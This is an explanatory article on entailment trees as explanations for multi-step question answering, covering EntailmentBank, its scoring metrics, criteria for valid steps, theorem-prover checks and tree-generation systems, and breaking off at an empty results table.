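# Entailment trees as explanations of multi-step reasoning in question answering systems

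## What an entailment tree is

An entailment tree explains an answer as a series of small inferences. Simple facts are at the bottom. Two or three of them together lead to a new statement, which combines with others, and so on up to a single sentence at the top that states the answer. Researchers build these trees for question answering systems, which are programs that answer questions asked in ordinary language. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the format, along with EntailmentBank, the first dataset of multi-step entailment trees.

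A system can answer many questions, such as what the capital of Peru is, by quoting a page that states the answer. These questions don't need an entailment tree. School science questions often require combining several facts. For example, the answer to "What keeps Mars in orbit around the Sun?" is gravity, but a textbook may never mention Mars, gravity and orbits in the same sentence. A reader can infer the answer from three facts: gravity causes orbits, the planets of the solar system orbit the Sun, and Mars is one of those planets.

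Systems usually explained such an answer by listing the relevant sentences, which the field calls a rationale. A rationale can contain all the right sentences without showing how they combine, so the reader has to work out which sentences belong together and what each group establishes. This matters most when the answer is wrong, because the reader can't tell from a list whether the system started from a false fact or misused a true one. Dalvi and colleagues wanted explanations that a person could debug by finding the faulty step and teaching the system better. A complete tree can be correct but tedious to read. They focused on correctness and deliberately set aside the question of how much of the tree to show a user.

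### The parts of a tree

The *hypothesis* is the question and a candidate answer rewritten as one declarative sentence. In the Allen Institute for AI's *SciTail Dataset*, a collection of sentence pairs made from science questions, one question is how stems transport water to the rest of the plant. Combining it with option C, "through a system of tubes", gives the hypothesis that stems transport water through a system of tubes. A wrong option would give a false hypothesis. SciTail pairs the hypothesis with a single supporting sentence from the web. In an entailment tree, the hypothesis is the root, and the support beneath it can have many levels.

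The *leaf facts*, at the lowest level of the tree, are sentences taken as given. They come from a collection of texts (a corpus) or, in some later systems, from the model's own knowledge. An *entailment step* is one inference from two or more premises to one conclusion. A conclusion that serves as a premise higher in the tree is an *intermediate conclusion*. It is not in the corpus, so a person or a model has to write it.

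*An Entailment Tree Generation Approach for Multimodal Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2024) extends entailment trees to questions whose evidence is not only text. It defines a tree as a tuple *T* = (*h*, *L*, *E*, *S*), where *h* is the hypothesis, *L* the set of leaf facts, *E* the set of intermediate conclusions and *S* the list of steps. The leaves must come from a corpus *C*, so *L* ⊆ *C*. For a tree to be valid, Dalvi and colleagues also require that each non-leaf node be entailed by its children, the nodes directly beneath it.

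Each step produces one intermediate conclusion, except the last, which produces the hypothesis. A tree with |*L*| leaves and |*E*| intermediate conclusions therefore has |*E*| + 1 steps and |*L*| + |*E*| + 1 nodes.

### The Mars tree, in full

Zheng, Malon and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Role of Reasoning Structures for Constructing Proofs*, print a tree for the Mars question as a model for language models to imitate. The hypothesis is "gravity causes mars to orbit around the sun". Below it the system has 25 numbered candidate sentences, of which the tree uses four:

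```
gravity causes mars to orbit around the sun                [hypothesis]
|
+-- mars is a planet in the solar system                   [intermediate]
|     +-- mars is a kind of planet                         [leaf, sent21]
|     +-- mars is located in the solar system              [leaf, sent23]
|
+-- gravity causes the planets in the solar system
    to orbit the sun                                       [intermediate]
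      +-- gravity causes orbits                            [leaf, sent4]
      +-- planets in the solar system orbit the sun        [leaf, sent20]
```

The tree has three steps. One combines two facts about Mars, that it is a planet and that it is in the solar system. Another applies the general fact that gravity causes orbits to the planets' orbits around the Sun. The last step replaces "the planets" with Mars, which gives the hypothesis. Each step adds one node to the four leaves, so the tree has seven nodes.

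A language model produces text from left to right, so it needs a way to write this shape on one line. In the notation of Dalvi and colleagues each input sentence has a label (sent1, sent2 and so on), each intermediate conclusion has a label beginning with int, and "hypot" stands for the hypothesis. The sign "&" means "and", and "->" means "entails". The line begins at the leaves and works up:

```
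sent21 & sent23 -> int1: mars is a planet in the solar system;
sent4 & sent20 -> int2: gravity causes the planets in the solar
system to orbit the sun; int1 & int2 -> hypot
```

The leaves need only their labels, since their wording is already in the input. An intermediate conclusion is new, so its sentence follows its label the first time the label appears. Zheng and colleagues list the step about gravity before the step about Mars, which changes the numbering of the two intermediate conclusions but not the tree.

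The original illustration is shorter. Its first step takes sent2 and sent5 to "Eruptions block sunlight", and its second takes that conclusion and sent4 to the hypothesis. Written out, it is:

```
sent2 & sent5 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight; sent4 & int1 -> hypot
```

This tree is a chain, because each step after the first combines the previous conclusion only with new leaves. The Mars tree branches, because its top step combines two conclusions reached separately.

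### What "entails" means here

In logic, premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever all the premises are true. EntailmentBank's annotators used a weaker standard from research on *textual entailment*, which requires only that "a person would typically infer" the conclusion.

Neither textual nor logical entailment guarantees the other, as Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) show in *Defining Textual Entailment*. From the statement that most passengers in a crash survived, readers infer that some died. This does not follow logically, since the statement would still be true if everybody had lived. A set of axioms, meanwhile, logically implies all its theorems, including some so hard that nobody has found the proof. No ordinary reader would infer those from the axioms, so they are not textual entailments. The paper defends a definition based on what a typical reader would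 be *justified* in inferring, which guards against counting a common mistake as an entailment.

The Stanford NLP Group's *Explanation of Sentence Classification* divides the inferences that people accept into "entailed" and "implied". An inference is entailed if there is no reasonable world in which the text is true and the hypothesis is false, and implied otherwise. For example, a text reporting that someone made a claim at most implies that the claim is true.

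In many EntailmentBank steps, the conclusion is merely implied and does not strictly follow from the premises. In *entailment bank*, a copy of the dataset in plain sentences on Hugging Face, one step goes from "Spiral is a kind of shape" and "Galaxies can be classified by shape" to the conclusion that a spiral galaxy is a type of galaxy. Most readers will accept this step because they supply the missing fact, that some galaxies are spiral, without noticing. But if "triangle" replaces "spiral", the premises remain true while the conclusion becomes false. The Mars tree has a milder case. "Gravity causes orbits" does not strictly mean that gravity causes *every* orbit, and a logician would want that premise before drawing any conclusion about the planets.

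Under the loose standard, an argument can get weaker as steps are added. Korman and colleagues find that textual entailment is nontransitive: A may entail B and B entail C, although A does not entail C. This can happen if "entails" means "makes very likely", because each step adds some doubt. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others. Then the chance that all the steps hold is about 86% for a three-step tree and about 42% for a seventeen-step tree. A tree can therefore be a weak argument for its hypothesis even if every step looks fine.

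Textual entailment is also nonmonotonic: a further premise can undo a conclusion, which never happens in formal deduction. For example, adding "in fact, nobody was killed" to the sentence about the crash invalidates the inference that some passengers died. Whether a tree's conclusion holds therefore depends a little on the premises the tree leaves out.

Textual entailment normally lets readers use common knowledge, so "There are Algerians in Paris" entails that there are Algerians in France. EntailmentBank is stricter about this, because its annotators were told to write such knowledge down. In one of their trees, the conclusion that Alaska is in the northern hemisphere rests on two separate leaves, one stating that Alaska is in the United States and the other that the United States is in the northern hemisphere.

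### Chains of thought and formal proofs

A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a language model writes out in ordinary prose before giving an answer. It may well contain every sentence of an entailment tree, but it usually does not record which earlier sentences each new one depends on, so a reader who doubts one sentence cannot tell which others would lose their support. The Mars tree records these dependencies, so a reader can see that if "mars is a kind of planet" were false, the intermediate conclusion about Mars and the hypothesis would lose their support, but the conclusion about gravity and the planets would not.

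Prose also presents steps one after another, but Zheng and colleagues point out that the steps of a proof often branch. They divided EntailmentBank problems by whether the gold tree (the tree that human annotators wrote) is a chain or has branches. They then gave GPT-4 a few worked examples and asked it for a chain of thought. At depth three, the facts it chose scored 0.33 against the gold leaves on chains and 0.25 on branching trees, where 1 would be a perfect match. At depth five, the scores were 0.10 and 0.06. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the heavier planning that branches require. Size may also explain part of it, since a branching tree usually has more facts to find than a chain of the same depth.

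Each arrow in an entailment tree stands for a judgment about English sentences, which a person or a trained model has to make. The line notation can mislead by making the tree look like a *formal proof*. A formal proof uses an artificial language with fixed rules, so a program can check each line by its form alone, regardless of what the symbols mean. Entailment trees lack this mechanical check, but they can deal with material that nobody has translated into logic, which includes nearly all of school science.

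In all these formats, a tree that meets every condition above is a good argument for its hypothesis, but it does not show that the system used that reasoning to reach its answer.

### EntailmentBank

Dalvi and colleagues built on three earlier projects. Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) published *WorldTree*, a corpus of explanations for elementary science questions that links facts by their shared words but doesn't state the inferences between them. eQASC, a dataset from 2020, marks entailments, but only single steps from two sentences to a hypothesis. ProofWriter, a system from 2021, generates whole proofs from facts and rules written in English, and the EntailmentWriter models released with EntailmentBank are based on its method.

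The questions in EntailmentBank come from ARC, a set of 7,787 multiple-choice grade-school science questions, and most of the facts come from the second version of WorldTree. Three trained annotators, graduate and undergraduate students, wrote trees for 1,840 randomly chosen questions. Under their guidelines, each step should be one that a person would accept and should contain only one inference, such as applying a rule or joining two facts. The whole tree had to build complex conclusions from simpler facts and end in the question with its answer. It also had to be explicit, and the informal aim was to include everything a young child would need to know.

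For each question, an annotator saw the correct answer and a ranked pool of facts that might be relevant. The annotator first sorted the promising facts on a worksheet, then dragged them into place in a web tool, usually starting from the lowest leaves and writing intermediate conclusions on the way up. If the pool lacked a fact, the annotator could write one. A second annotator then reviewed each step. The work took about 20 minutes per question and about 600 paid hours in total. Because the annotators started from the correct answer, a gold tree justifies a known answer but doesn't show how someone would have found it.

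The dataset contains 5,881 entailment steps, or 3.2 per tree, and the average tree has 7.6 nodes. *METGEN* (2022), a later system for building trees, reports the same averages. (The original paper's introduction still gives 6.6 nodes and 2.7 steps, which do not match the paper's own totals.) Subtracting steps from nodes leaves about 4.4 leaf facts per tree, so the Mars tree is close to typical. Half the trees have only one or two steps, and the rest have between 3 and 17. Of the questions, 1,313 are for training, 187 for development and 340 for the final test.

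A one-step tree may need only two leaves. For the question of which cycle takes 24 hours, where the answer is the Earth's rotation, the annotator used these: a complete rotation takes one day, and a day is 24 hours. *LogiCoT* (2023), a project that turns such trees into training examples for language models, prints a two-step tree, both in the line notation and in words, for why the constellation Leo changes its place in the sky through the year. The first step establishes that Leo is a constellation containing stars. The second adds the leaf that the Earth's revolution around the Sun makes stars appear in different areas of the sky at different times of year, which is nearly the whole answer. Because a tree explains its hypothesis only down to its leaves, this one doesn't explain why the Earth's motion has this effect.

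The top of a gold tree also doesn't always match the answer exactly. One question asks how many days the Moon takes to travel around the Earth, and the correct option is 27. The tree in *entailment bank* equates a month with 27 to 31 days and concludes that the journey takes around that long. Both the step and the conclusion are reasonable, but they would have supported a rival option of 30 days equally well.

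Dalvi and colleagues sorted 100 randomly chosen steps from the training trees into six types, based on the inference each requires.

| Type of inference | Share of steps | What happens in the step |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 42% | One thing takes the place of another, often a member the place of its class |
| Inference from a rule | 33% | One premise is a rule, and the other supplies a case of it |
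| Further specification or conjunction | 15% | The conclusion joins the details of both premises |
| Class from properties | 4% | A thing's properties settle what kind of thing it is |
| Property inheritance | 4% | A thing gains a property through another property it has |
| Sequential inference | 3% | Several premises give the order of a process |

In an example of substitution, the premises are that a mirror is a kind of reflective object and that reflective objects reflect light waves. The conclusion is that a mirror reflects light waves. As an example of inference from a rule, one tree contains the rule that two species with similar characteristics may share a common ancestor. Rhinoceroses and horses have similar characteristics, so they might share one. An example of inferring a class from properties starts with the definition of a compound as two or more elements chemically combined.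 Sodium chloride fits this definition, so it is a compound.

Substitution and rules, the types closest to textbook logic, make up three quarters of the sample. The shares for the rare types are rough at best because each is based on only three or four steps, and the published figures add up to 101%. Still, the sample shows that a system needs more than one type of inference, since swapping one word for another handles the mirror example but not the rhinoceros example.

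### The three tasks

EntailmentBank includes three tasks. In each, the system receives the hypothesis, the question and the correct answer, and has to produce the tree. The tasks differ in which other sentences the system receives.

In *Task 1* the system gets exactly the leaf facts of the gold tree. In the Mars example, it would get the four leaves above and have to group them correctly and write the two intermediate conclusions. *Task 2* adds distractors, normally 15 to 20 sentences that the gold tree does not use. Some are easy to dismiss, such as the facts in the Mars list that Isaac Newton discovered the theory of gravity and that Proxima Centauri is a star. Another, that the Sun is the strongest source of gravity in the solar system, is harder to dismiss, because a physics teacher might well want it in the explanation.

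In *Task 3*, the full problem, the system has to find its leaves in the whole corpus, which consists of WorldTree and the science facts that the annotators added. The corpus does not always contain every leaf. For example, one question in the dataset asks what season it is in Florida when the South Pole is tilted toward the Sun. Its tree needs the tilt as a leaf, but the tilt is part of the question's scenario rather than a standing fact of science. Tasks 1 and 2 include such leaves in the input, but in Task 3 the system has to extract them from the question.

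For automatic scoring, Dalvi and colleagues treat the gold tree as the only correct one, apart from harmless reorderings. The inputs in the first two tasks are short, so few other valid trees are possible. Task 3 uses a whole corpus, which allows many more, so for each question they remove the few sentences that closely resemble the gold leaves. They acknowledge that this is not foolproof.

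## Valid steps and correct trees

A *step* is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. For example, "whales are fish" and "fish breathe through gills" validly lead to the false conclusion that whales breathe through gills. A *tree* is valid if its leaves are true, all its steps are valid and its root is the hypothesis. A tree *matches the gold tree* if it has the same leaves and steps as the annotators' tree, and its intermediate conclusions have about the same meaning as theirs.

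Researchers mostly want to know whether a tree is valid, but the automatic scoring of Dalvi and colleagues only measures how closely it matches the gold tree. A valid tree may differ from the gold tree and so score lower, while a tree that matches the gold tree repeats any mistakes the annotators made.

### Scoring a tree against the gold tree

Suppose a system explains the Mars answer with this tree:

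```
sent21 & sent23 -> int1: mars is a planet in the solar system;
int1 & sent20 -> int2: mars orbits the sun; int2 & sent4 -> hypot
```

This tree has the same four leaves as the gold tree, and most people would accept each step. Unlike in the gold tree, the first conclusion is that Mars orbits the Sun, and gravity comes in only after that.

A system can number and word its intermediate conclusions as it likes, so the scoring program first has to pair them with the gold ones. It ignores the wording and looks at the leaves beneath each conclusion. For two sets of leaves *A* and *B* it computes the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of leaves in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

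*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Each predicted conclusion goes with the gold conclusion that has the highest similarity. If it shares no leaves with any of them, it goes with a blank dummy. (Some systems that learn by reinforcement use the same pairing to reward single steps.) For the tree above, the similarities are:

| Predicted conclusion | Leaves beneath it | Similarity to the gold conclusion about Mars {21, 23} | Similarity to the gold conclusion about gravity {4, 20} |
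|---|---|---|---|
| mars is a planet in the solar system | 21, 23 | 2/2 = 1 | 0/4 = 0 |
| mars orbits the sun | 20, 21, 23 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

Both predicted conclusions are therefore matched to the gold conclusion that Mars is a planet in the solar system, and the gold conclusion about gravity has no match.

The program then scores the leaves, the steps and the intermediate conclusions separately. Each gets an *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted items that are correct) and recall (the share of gold items that the system found). In this example, the leaves score 100%. A step is correct only if its premises exactly match those of the gold step. Only one of the three predicted steps matches one of the three gold steps, so step F1 is 33%.

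The program compares each pair of intermediate conclusions using BLEURT, a trained model that rates how close two sentences are in meaning. It counts a conclusion as correct if the rating is above 0.28. "Mars orbits the sun" should fail because it is paired with a different statement. Dalvi and colleagues chose the threshold using part of a set of 300 pairs that they had labelled by hand. They report a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.80 across the labelled examples, which means the program rejects about one in eight conclusions that a person would accept and accepts one in five that a person would reject.

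Each of the three parts also has an *AllCorrect* score, which is 1 if its F1 is 100% and 0 otherwise. *Overall AllCorrect* is 1 only if all three parts are perfect, so the example tree gets 0.

Large trees rarely pass such a strict test. On Task 2, the EntailmentWriter model produced a perfect match for 79% of the questions with one-step gold trees and 18% of those with two-step trees. It produced only three perfect matches for the 169 questions with larger gold trees. Its choice of leaves got worse much more slowly, and leaf F1 was still about 87% for five-step trees. Some of the drop in perfect matches may come from the metric, since a larger tree usually has more valid rearrangements.

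### Valid trees that score zero

Dalvi and colleagues describe a simple pattern in which the metric fails. Suppose the leaves are that a nail is made of iron, that iron is a metal and that metals conduct electricity. The gold tree combines all three at once to conclude that a nail conducts electricity, while the system uses two steps:

```
gold:       sent1 & sent2 & sent3 -> hypot
predicted:  sent1 & sent2 -> int1: a nail is made of metal;
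            int1 & sent3 -> hypot
```

Leaf F1 is 100%, but neither predicted step has the gold step's three premises, so step precision is 0 out of 2, step recall is 0 out of 1, and step F1 is 0. Both trees are valid. The predicted one arguably follows the annotation guidelines better, because each step is supposed to contain a single inference.

To see how often the metric rejects good trees, Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 random Task 1 trees by hand. They judged 58% fully correct, compared with 35.6% according to the metric (their results table gives 35.3%). With a sample of 50, the human figure could be off by about 14 percentage points either way, but even the low end is above the metric's figure. The error matters more because it affects systems unequally. A system that tends to take small steps will lose more points than one that has learned the annotators' habits.

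They also looked for the main problem in each of 50 trees that the metric had marked as imperfect:

| Problem | Share of trees |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing leaves | about 50% |
| None: the tree is valid but the metric rejected it | about 25% |
| Right leaves but an invalid step | about 20% |
| A conclusion that nothing further up uses | about 5% |
| Right steps but a wrong intermediate conclusion | under 5% |

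If a leaf is missing, all the conclusions above it can be wrong. In one example, the answer to why mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide is that it helps them find food. The system left out the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood, so it could not connect animals with food. In another tree, the system had the right leaves but combined "a person is in a dark room" with "a person is looking into the dark room". It concluded that the person outside can see the one inside, which contradicts the answer it was supposed to explain.

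Imperfect trees still contain good steps. Of 100 steps sampled from such trees, 30 were correct and 13 nearly correct. Among the failures, 47% had a conclusion that didn't follow from the premises, often because the model had used a fact from elsewhere in its input. Another 41% repeated one of the premises. These repetitions count as failures even though they meet the definition of a valid step, since every sentence follows from itself.

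### What makes a step valid

The annotators' standard, that a person would typically infer the conclusion, doesn't settle such cases. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) reports that some researchers use an even looser standard, counting a step as valid if it doesn't contradict the earlier ones. By that standard, a sentence about Isaac Newton discovering the theory of gravity would count as a valid step anywhere in the Mars tree.

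Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, tried to make the standard more precise. Informal logic is the study of everyday arguments, and one of its classic tests is whether the premises are relevant, acceptable and sufficient. A premise is relevant if its truth makes a difference to the conclusion. For the conclusion that birds can fly, "birds have wings" is more relevant than "the earth has oxygen". Premises are sufficient if together they make it reasonable to believe the conclusion.

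In their scheme, an annotator rates each premise from 1 to 5 for relevance, factuality and redundancy, then rates the whole step from 1 to 5 for sufficiency. More than 30 written conditions limit the sufficiency score, and a step counts as valid if that score is 4 or 5.

Under the conditions, a step scores at most 2 if a premise essentially restates the conclusion. This limit doesn't apply if another premise links the two wordings, because the step then involves at least some inference.

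A step that omits a premise can still get a 4 and pass if a ten-year-old would work out the premise from context. If not, it can get at most a 3. The EntailmentBank step about spiral galaxies therefore passes only if ten-year-olds know that some galaxies are spiral. This test gives annotators a definite question, but they still have to guess what children know.

True premises and a true conclusion don't make a step valid either. One step in the dataset concludes that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises are that the changes in the canyon's landscape include becoming wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the Grand Canyon is a landscape. These premises are all true, but they don't establish that erosion widened this canyon. One premise also adds almost nothing, and the annotators gave the step a 2.

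Many science facts are generalisations with exceptions. Under the scheme, a premise gets full marks for factuality if its only exceptions are extreme cases unrelated to the question. "Birds can fly" would be acceptable in a tree about sparrows but not in one about penguins.

Four of the paper's authors used this scheme to label about 1,000 steps that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had proposed. Some steps were for ARC science questions and the rest for HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Two people rated each step and agreed 79% of the time, compared with 70% and 61% in two earlier datasets. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53, only about halfway between chance (0) and perfect agreement (1), compared with 0.34 and 0.31 in the earlier datasets. The comparison somewhat overstates the scheme's advantage, because its annotators had written the conditions themselves and the earlier datasets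 contain different steps.

Only 27% of the steps passed. Almost half had at least one irrelevant premise, and 36% had a redundant one. The ratings also show that the truth of the leaves needs a separate check. Annotators rated factuality for the ARC questions, and no step towards a wrong answer passed. They did not rate it for HotpotQA, where some steps towards wrong answers passed because the conclusion would have followed if the premises had been true.

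Weir and colleagues then tested whether models could pick out the valid steps, using a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to precision. GPT-4, given the conditions and some examples, scored 59 on ARC and 53 on HotpotQA. Entailer, an earlier system that builds trees and checks their steps, scored 48 and 38. A small model trained on GPT-4's ratings did best, scoring 66 and 56. The scores show that the task was hard in 2024, but these models are now years old, so it may not be as hard for current ones.

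### Translating steps into logic

A stricter approach is to translate each step into first-order logic, where a program can check it. In this notation, "every planet in the solar system orbits the Sun" becomes

∀*x* (Planet(*x*) ∧ InSolarSystem(*x*) → OrbitsSun(*x*)).

If Planet(mars) and InSolarSystem(mars) are also given, then OrbitsSun(mars) follows. A program called a theorem prover checks this by adding the negation of the conclusion to the premises and looking for a contradiction.

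Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment*, split the EntailmentBank trees into single steps, had models translate each sentence into first-order logic, and ran a prover on the results. The prover confirmed 2.9% of the test steps when GPT-4o did the translating and 7.4% when a small model trained for the task did. When that model translated each sentence in 16 ways and a step counted if any combination of translations worked, the prover confirmed 32.8%.

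Many proofs fail because the translations don't fit together, so the success rate doesn't show that over 90% of EntailmentBank's steps are invalid. If one sentence becomes Planet(mars) and another uses PlanetInSolarSystem(*x*), the prover treats the two as unrelated. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model writes "ash" in one formula and "ashCloud" in the next. Other proofs presumably fail because the step leaves something out, as the spiral galaxy step does. The success rate alone can't distinguish these causes.

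A successful proof can also be misleading, because contradictory premises imply any conclusion. Lee and colleagues therefore discard any proof that doesn't use all the premises, or whose conclusion introduces new terms. But EntailmentBank contains only steps that people accepted, so the 32.8% doesn't measure how many bad steps the same translator would help to prove.

Provers do much better when a formal vocabulary already exists. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, studied P-FOLIO, a set of logic problems with step-by-step solutions written by people. Each step cites its premises, much as in an entailment tree. The problems come with formulas, so the translating model could reuse their terms. The prover confirmed 1,075 of 1,305 steps, or 82%. The choice of problems also raised this rate, because they call for strict deduction and Ansari and Liza had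 excluded 354 whose formulas did not support the labelled answer.

Still, only 202 of the 386 solutions passed in full. Of the 230 failed steps, 191 followed from the problem's complete list of premises, so the writer had usually just cited too few. For example, one step concludes that some German politician sat in both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. It cites the sentence about Heinrich Schmidt's memberships but not the one identifying him as a German politician. A system that cited both would have given a better step but failed to match the reference. Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 failures by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to translation and 7 to the dataset's formulas. They also checked 50 passing steps and found 46 faithful translations.

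A failed proof can help to repair an explanation. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) built a system called Explanation-Refiner. A language model translates an explanation into formulas for Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs. If the proof fails, the system tells the model which step failed, and the model rewrites the explanation, for up to ten rounds. A failure may show that the explanation lacks a rule connecting two of its facts, as in an example from a similar system in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026). In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) added a grammatical analysis of each sentence, checks on the formulas and more detailed feedback.

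Both versions started from human-written explanations, 100 from each of three datasets. The table shows the share that passed before and after rewriting:

| System and model | e-SNLI (one sentence) | QASC (usually two) | WorldTree (up to 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 | 36% → 84% | 12% → 55% | 2% → 37% |
| 2025 version, DeepSeek-V3 | 41% → 95% | 17% → 90% | 7% → 73% |

The WorldTree explanations almost never passed as written. Some of these failures come from the translation, as with EntailmentBank. The second figure in each pair measures how often a model can rewrite an explanation until it passes, so it is not evidence that the original was valid.

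An explanation can pass the prover's check and still be flawed. A few of the rewritten explanations passed by repeating the premise or the hypothesis, which provers accept as valid. Generalizations can also become false when rewritten, because "all" in logic allows no exceptions. One rewritten explanation stated that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false of snakes. Such false sentences appeared in only about 2% of the rewritten QASC explanations.

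Wrong quantifiers, such as "all" where the sentence means "some", are harder to catch because a formula can be wrong and still prove the conclusion. When Quan and colleagues removed their quantifier check, the pass rate on QASC with DeepSeek-V3 rose from 90% to 93%, but people who read the formulas found quantifier errors in 35% of them, 10 percentage points more than with the check.

A prover may also reach the conclusion by a different route from the one in the explanation. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) makes the same point about mathematical proofs, where a formal proof accepted by the proof checker Lean shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof may still contain errors. The explanations in Quan and colleagues' experiments are lists of facts, so a pass shows that the facts are enough to prove the conclusion. To test whether a particular *tree* is valid, the prover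 has to check each step separately, using only that step's premises.

### Scoring without a gold tree

A method that can judge single steps can also score a whole tree without a gold tree for comparison. Weir and colleagues had GPT-4 rate every step according to their conditions and took the lowest rating as the tree's score, reasoning that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step. This approach accepts any valid arrangement of the premises, including the two-step tree about the nail, but it ignores how small doubts add up in a long tree.

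On EntailmentBank questions, one tree-building system's average score rose from 71.6 to 75.2 when it filtered its steps with models trained on GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4 also did the scoring, so part of the gain may only reflect agreement with GPT-4. But the system's answers also became more accurate, which agreement with GPT-4 can't explain.

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) checks steps while a model is still reasoning. Each step must state a single relation between two things, and a separate verifier model checks whether the supplied passages support it before the next step begins. If the verifier finds no support, it returns feedback on what to fix. This mainly tests whether a step agrees with the sources, which is closer to checking leaves than inferences. *SAFE* improved answer accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points across three sets of Wikipedia questions. When the models checked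 their own steps instead, average accuracy fell slightly, from 76.7% to 75.2%.

Kwon and colleagues also searched the benchmarks for a supported path from each question to its answer. Depending on the dataset, they found none for 3% to 14% of the questions and left these out of their tests. The language model that did the searching may have missed some paths.

Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, recover the tree from ordinary prose. They cut a model's written reasoning into segments. A language model then judges whether small groups of earlier segments entail a later one, merely imply it, contradict it or have no bearing on it. A search program works backwards from each segment, which passes if at least one group supports it and every member of that group is itself supported, all the way back to the question. Each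 segment that passes is the root of a small tree. The method doesn't check facts, so a false claim that appears to follow from the question can support later segments.

They tested the method on mathematical proofs and on 40 real urology cases, in which physicians had labelled 305 segments. Their main measure, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of good segments accepted and the share of bad segments rejected. On the urology cases, four open models scored between 0.08 and 0.37 when they judged segments directly, because they accepted nearly everything. With the search, the same models scored between 0.55 and 0.58. On the mathematical proofs, the search helped two models and slightly hurt the other two.

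The urology result is weaker than it looks, because a judge that accepted half the segments at random would score 0.50. Leniency also lowers a judge's balanced F1, even if the judge tells good segments from bad ones fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging directly, accepted 90% of the good segments and rejected 41% of the bad ones. The best version with the search accepted 53% and rejected 64%. These two shares add up to 131% for Claude and 117% for the search version, compared with an average of 100% for a random judge. By this measure, Kohli and colleagues' method separates good reasoning from bad less well than a strong model that reads the text directly.

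## Generating a tree whole or one step at a time

The first tree-building systems learned by imitating gold trees. Given the input for a question, the model is trained to produce the annotators' tree. The systems differ in how much of the tree they produce at once and in what information the model has while it writes each step.

### Writing the whole tree at once

EntailmentWriter writes the whole tree as one line of text in the notation with "&" and "->". Dalvi and colleagues built it from T5, a language model that turns one text into another, and trained the largest version of T5, with 11 billion parameters, on EntailmentBank. The input *x* contains the hypothesis, the question, the answer and the labelled sentences. The output *y* is the tree, which the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole tree is therefore a product:

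P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) · P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · … · P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

Training raises this probability for the gold trees. It does not check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so the model learns to make valid inferences only as far as they help it predict the annotators' text.

EntailmentWriter's Overall AllCorrect score was 35.3% on Task 1, 25.6% on Task 2 and 2.9% on Task 3. A version based on T5-large, with about a fifteenth as many parameters, scored 33.5%, 20.9% and 2.4%, so the larger model did only a little better.

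Task 3 adds a retrieval problem. The whole corpus doesn't fit in T5's input, so a separate model first picks the 25 sentences that look most relevant to the question and answer. On average, these include 66.1% of the facts in the gold tree. But a perfect tree needs all of its leaves, and *METGEN* reports that at least one is missing for 68% of the questions, so even a flawless tree builder could match the gold tree for only about a third of them. EntailmentWriter scores far below that limit, so retrieval is not its only problem. Dalvi and colleagues also reused their Task 2 model for Task 3, and its training inputs had always contained every leaf.

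### The leak between steps

In the formula above, every token depends on the whole of *x*, so when EntailmentWriter writes an intermediate conclusion, information can leak in from the hypothesis or any input sentence, not just the premises of that step. Such leaks explain many of the invalid conclusions that made up nearly half of the failed steps in Dalvi and colleagues' sample. Conclusions that repeated a premise were almost as common, probably because many gold conclusions share most of their words with one of their premises, so copying that premise comes fairly close to the gold conclusion.

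*Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) gives an example of a leak. The hypothesis is that the next new moon will occur on June 30. The premises are that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a moon phase occurs 28 days after its last occurrence. EntailmentWriter concluded that the next new moon will occur "28 days after June 2". The arithmetic fits the hypothesis, but neither premise mentions a date. In a more extreme case from Dalvi and colleagues, an early step should have concluded that longitudinal waves are also called compression waves, but the model wrote the hypothesis there instead and repeated it in the last step.

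A leak defeats the purpose of the tree, because a reader who doubts the date in the new moon example has nothing beneath that conclusion to check.

Some earlier systems prevented leaks by hiding the hypothesis from the model that wrote the conclusions. Yang and colleagues point out that such systems tend to produce valid steps that are irrelevant to the hypothesis. With 25 input sentences there are 300 possible pairs of premises, and most of them don't help prove the hypothesis. A good system has to use the hypothesis to choose premises without letting it leak into the conclusions.

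### Building the tree in steps

A stepwise system writes one step, adds its conclusion to the available sentences and repeats until it reaches the hypothesis. Between steps, it can fetch new facts, limit what the model has to work with or check the result. Three systems from 2022 use these opportunities in different ways. IRGR, by Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, retrieves facts before each step. *METGEN* restricts each inference to its own premises, and NLProofS, the system of Yang and colleagues, checks steps with a second model. All three write their steps with T5-large. The table shows their Overall AllCorrect scores in percent:

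| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
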